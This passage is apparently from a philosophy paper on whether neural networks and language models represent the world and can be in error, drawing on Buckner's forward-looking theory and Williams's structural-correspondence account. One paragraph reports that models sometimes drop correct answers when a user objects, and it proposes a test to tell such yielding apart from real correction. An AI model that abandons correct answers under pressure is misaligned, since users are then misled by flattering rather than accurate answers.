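The choice of translation matters too. Sutter and others have proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if we allow any translation τ, however complicated. We could then place the exception for the smirk in any step we liked. We can limit this freedom by allowing only simple translations, such as rotations, but some small networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear translation captures.

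We can test whether a network implements a given algorithm by examining only its present behaviour, including its behaviour under intervention. Deciding which algorithm it falls short of may also require looking at its training history. If the training set included pairs of smiles and smirks labelled as different, each wrong answer about them raised the loss. That gives us a reason to count the exception as an error, whichever algorithm is simpler.

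### What would the network learn from a surprise?

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases the standard of correctness on a system's future instead of its past. On his theory, a state's content is the property that the state would probably come to indicate better in its present environment through learning from errors, "if it is revised at all".

Suppose a plastic decoy activates an animal's state for ducks. The state leads the animal to expect feathers and quacking, but the animal finds neither. It adjusts the state, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking, so that decoys are less likely to activate it again. If further surprises would keep making the state respond more selectively to ducks, then the state already represents ducks, and it misrepresented the decoy as one. The animal doesn't need to know where these changes will lead. It only has to compare what it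 expected with what it perceives.

Buckner applies the theory to his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been better at distinguishing cats from tigers, so her mistake was not a decline from past success. But like most children, she would learn the difference, so her thought was already about cats and was false. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets regardless of the results has no content of this kind, though it may have a simpler kind that comes from evolution.

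The theory also predicts how an animal will extend what it has learned. In an experiment by Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, ravens learned to look through a peephole to find out where an experimenter had hidden food. Later they hid food themselves while the peephole was open and a recording of another raven played behind it. They guarded their food as they did when a rival was watching, although they could see no rival. Buckner takes this as evidence that ravens represent *seeing*, not just the direction of a visible rival's gaze.

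To apply a test based on this theory, one needs to know how the system would learn, but not how it was trained. Two identical networks with the same learning rule and surroundings would have the same contents, even if one was a swamp-network. But Buckner's full definition refers to "properly functioning" error correction, and one may need to know the system's history to say what counts as functioning properly.

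### Frozen weights and corrections in conversation

A network with frozen weights will not learn from any surprise. If its states represent whatever they would come to indicate better after more training, then what they represent depends on which training that is. New photographs of textured cats labelled "cat" would push the toy classifier towards detecting dogs better, while labels for fur would keep it detecting texture. Buckner also sets aside learning from an outsider's labels, because the outsider then provides what the theory is supposed to explain. And if a system could not improve even with strong evidence of its mistakes, he denies that it has contents beyond what it can distinguish. So the frozen dog classifier seems to be in the same position as the frog.

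Language models fit the theory better during pre-training, when they learn from the difference between predicted and actual text. If the next batch of text gave Adam Kalai's real birthday, that difference would move the model away from 3 July, so the date could count as an error under the theory. But if the next batch mostly repeated the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, training would keep the model close to that figure. The model's environment is text, so pre-training corrects a falsehood only where the text does.

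Many deployed models can correct themselves within a conversation, even though their weights stay the same. Suppose a chatbot says that Kalai was born on 3 July, searches the web, finds a date in autumn and withdraws its first answer. Its later answers in that conversation will probably be right, but in a new conversation it may well say 3 July again. Buckner requires a system to detect an error and to be disposed to change so that the error becomes less likely. The weights alone don't meet this condition, but the weights together with the text of the conversation arguably do, and the case would be stronger if the chatbot saved the correction and consulted it in later conversations. Othello-GPT's later layers also partly reversed the researchers' edits, but this didn't protect the network from the next edit.

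Models sometimes abandon right answers when a user objects, so a change of answer isn't always a correction. Researchers could test for this by objecting to 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. If the model withdraws 80 of the wrong answers and 78 of the right ones, it is mostly responding to the objection. If it withdraws 80 of the wrong ones and only 10 of the right ones, it has some way of distinguishing them. That would be better evidence that the wrong answers were errors by a standard the model can apply.

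### Maps of colours and capitals

On a *structural-correspondence* account, relations among internal states represent relations among things in the world, much as distances on a map represent distances between towns. A map with one town in the wrong place is still mostly accurate, so this kind of representation can be more or less accurate. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams asks what would show that a language model represents the world in this way.

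Williams holds that a correspondence between a network's states and the world counts as representation only if the network's processing is sensitive to the relations among those states and the correspondence helps to explain the network's success. Williams requires this because matches between structures are easy to find. In some language models, for example, words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity, and the patterns modestly match a standard three-dimensional chart of colours. This match might exist only because people use the words for similar colours in similar ways.

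An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provides some evidence of sensitivity. They found that models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular list of numbers to a layer's activity. When they added the list from a question about Poland to the activity for China, the model moved towards "Beijing". The same list worked for many other countries, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

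Whether a correspondence explains success depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Harding would let the researcher stipulate the task, whereas Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, uses the training history to decide what the task is.

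We also need to know which correspondence the model uses. Its states might match the real pairs of countries and capitals, or the words that writers most often put together, which for Australia are probably "Australia" and "Sydney". Williams proposes adjusting a layer to fit each pattern more closely in turn, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. Once we know from the network's history how to measure performance, this part of the test needs only the present network.

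Chen and colleagues did something close to this with two language models. When they pushed the activity for a city away from the city's real latitude and longitude, the models got much worse at naming its country. Pushing the activity towards the real coordinates helped only a little. The researchers did not compare these effects with the effects of fitting the activity to patterns of words. They also marked the answers against real geography. The models had only been pre-trained, so on Williams's view the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as text.
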